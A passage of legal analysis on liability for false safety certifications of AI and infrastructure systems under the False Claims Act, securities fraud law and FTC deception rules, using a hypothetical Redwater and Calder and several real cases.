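If Redwater sells power transmission to an Army base, a false certificate could lead to a suit under the False Claims Act. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty of $14,308 to $28,619 (in 2025) for each false claim. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf, as one did against the defense contractor MORSECORP, and keep up to 30 percent of the recovery. A federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that these suits are unconstitutional, but other courts have upheld them.

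Redwater might have sent the Army only monthly bills and no certificate. The Supreme Court dealt with that situation in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). A teenager in Massachusetts died of a seizure after treatment at a mental health clinic where many of the staff lacked the required licenses or supervision. The clinic had billed Medicaid using codes for specific services and types of staff. The Court held unanimously that a bill can be fraudulent if it describes the service but omits a violation that makes the description misleading. The violation must also be material, meaning that it would matter to the government's decision to pay, and the Court called this test demanding. A clause making compliance a condition of payment helps show that a violation is material but doesn't prove it. If officials know about the violation and keep paying, that is strong evidence that it isn't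 material.

The result for Redwater would depend on whether the Army cared about the certificate. An agency that cares should ask for a copy with the contract and refuse payment when the certificate lapses. The Act also requires actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard, so a certificate that was false through mere carelessness would probably not violate it. Calder could also be liable if it knowingly gave Redwater a false letter that led to the false bills.

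Investors face a similar hurdle. Suppose Redwater tells shareholders that RouteAid meets every federal standard, and its shares fall by a fifth after the blackout, when investors learn that the claim was false. Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, shareholders must prove that Redwater knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. The Supreme Court held in 2024, in *Macquarie v. Moab*, that saying nothing at all doesn't violate this rule, so a company that never mentions certification is safer from these suits than one that advertises it.

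A company's public description of its own security can lead to fraud claims. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had breached. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but kept the fraud claims about a "security statement" on the company's website, which described its password rules and access controls. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent. A developer's published frontier AI framework is very similar to that statement.

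Consumers are the group best protected against careless claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important, even if the company believed it. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate when, according to the FTC, independent testing found 53 percent. In 2024 it accused IntelliVision of claiming without evidence that its face recognition software had no racial or gender bias. If Calder advertised C-3 as "federally certified" because Redwater had certified RouteAid, the FTC would have a straightforward case, since the certificate covers one customer's system and not the model.

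The FTC can pursue certifiers as well. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and promised to recheck each site every year. The FTC found TRUSTe had skipped the check more than 1,000 times, and in 2014 the company agreed to pay $200,000. However, the agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and consumers can't sue under the FTC Act. They would have to use state consumer protection laws, many of which allow private suits.
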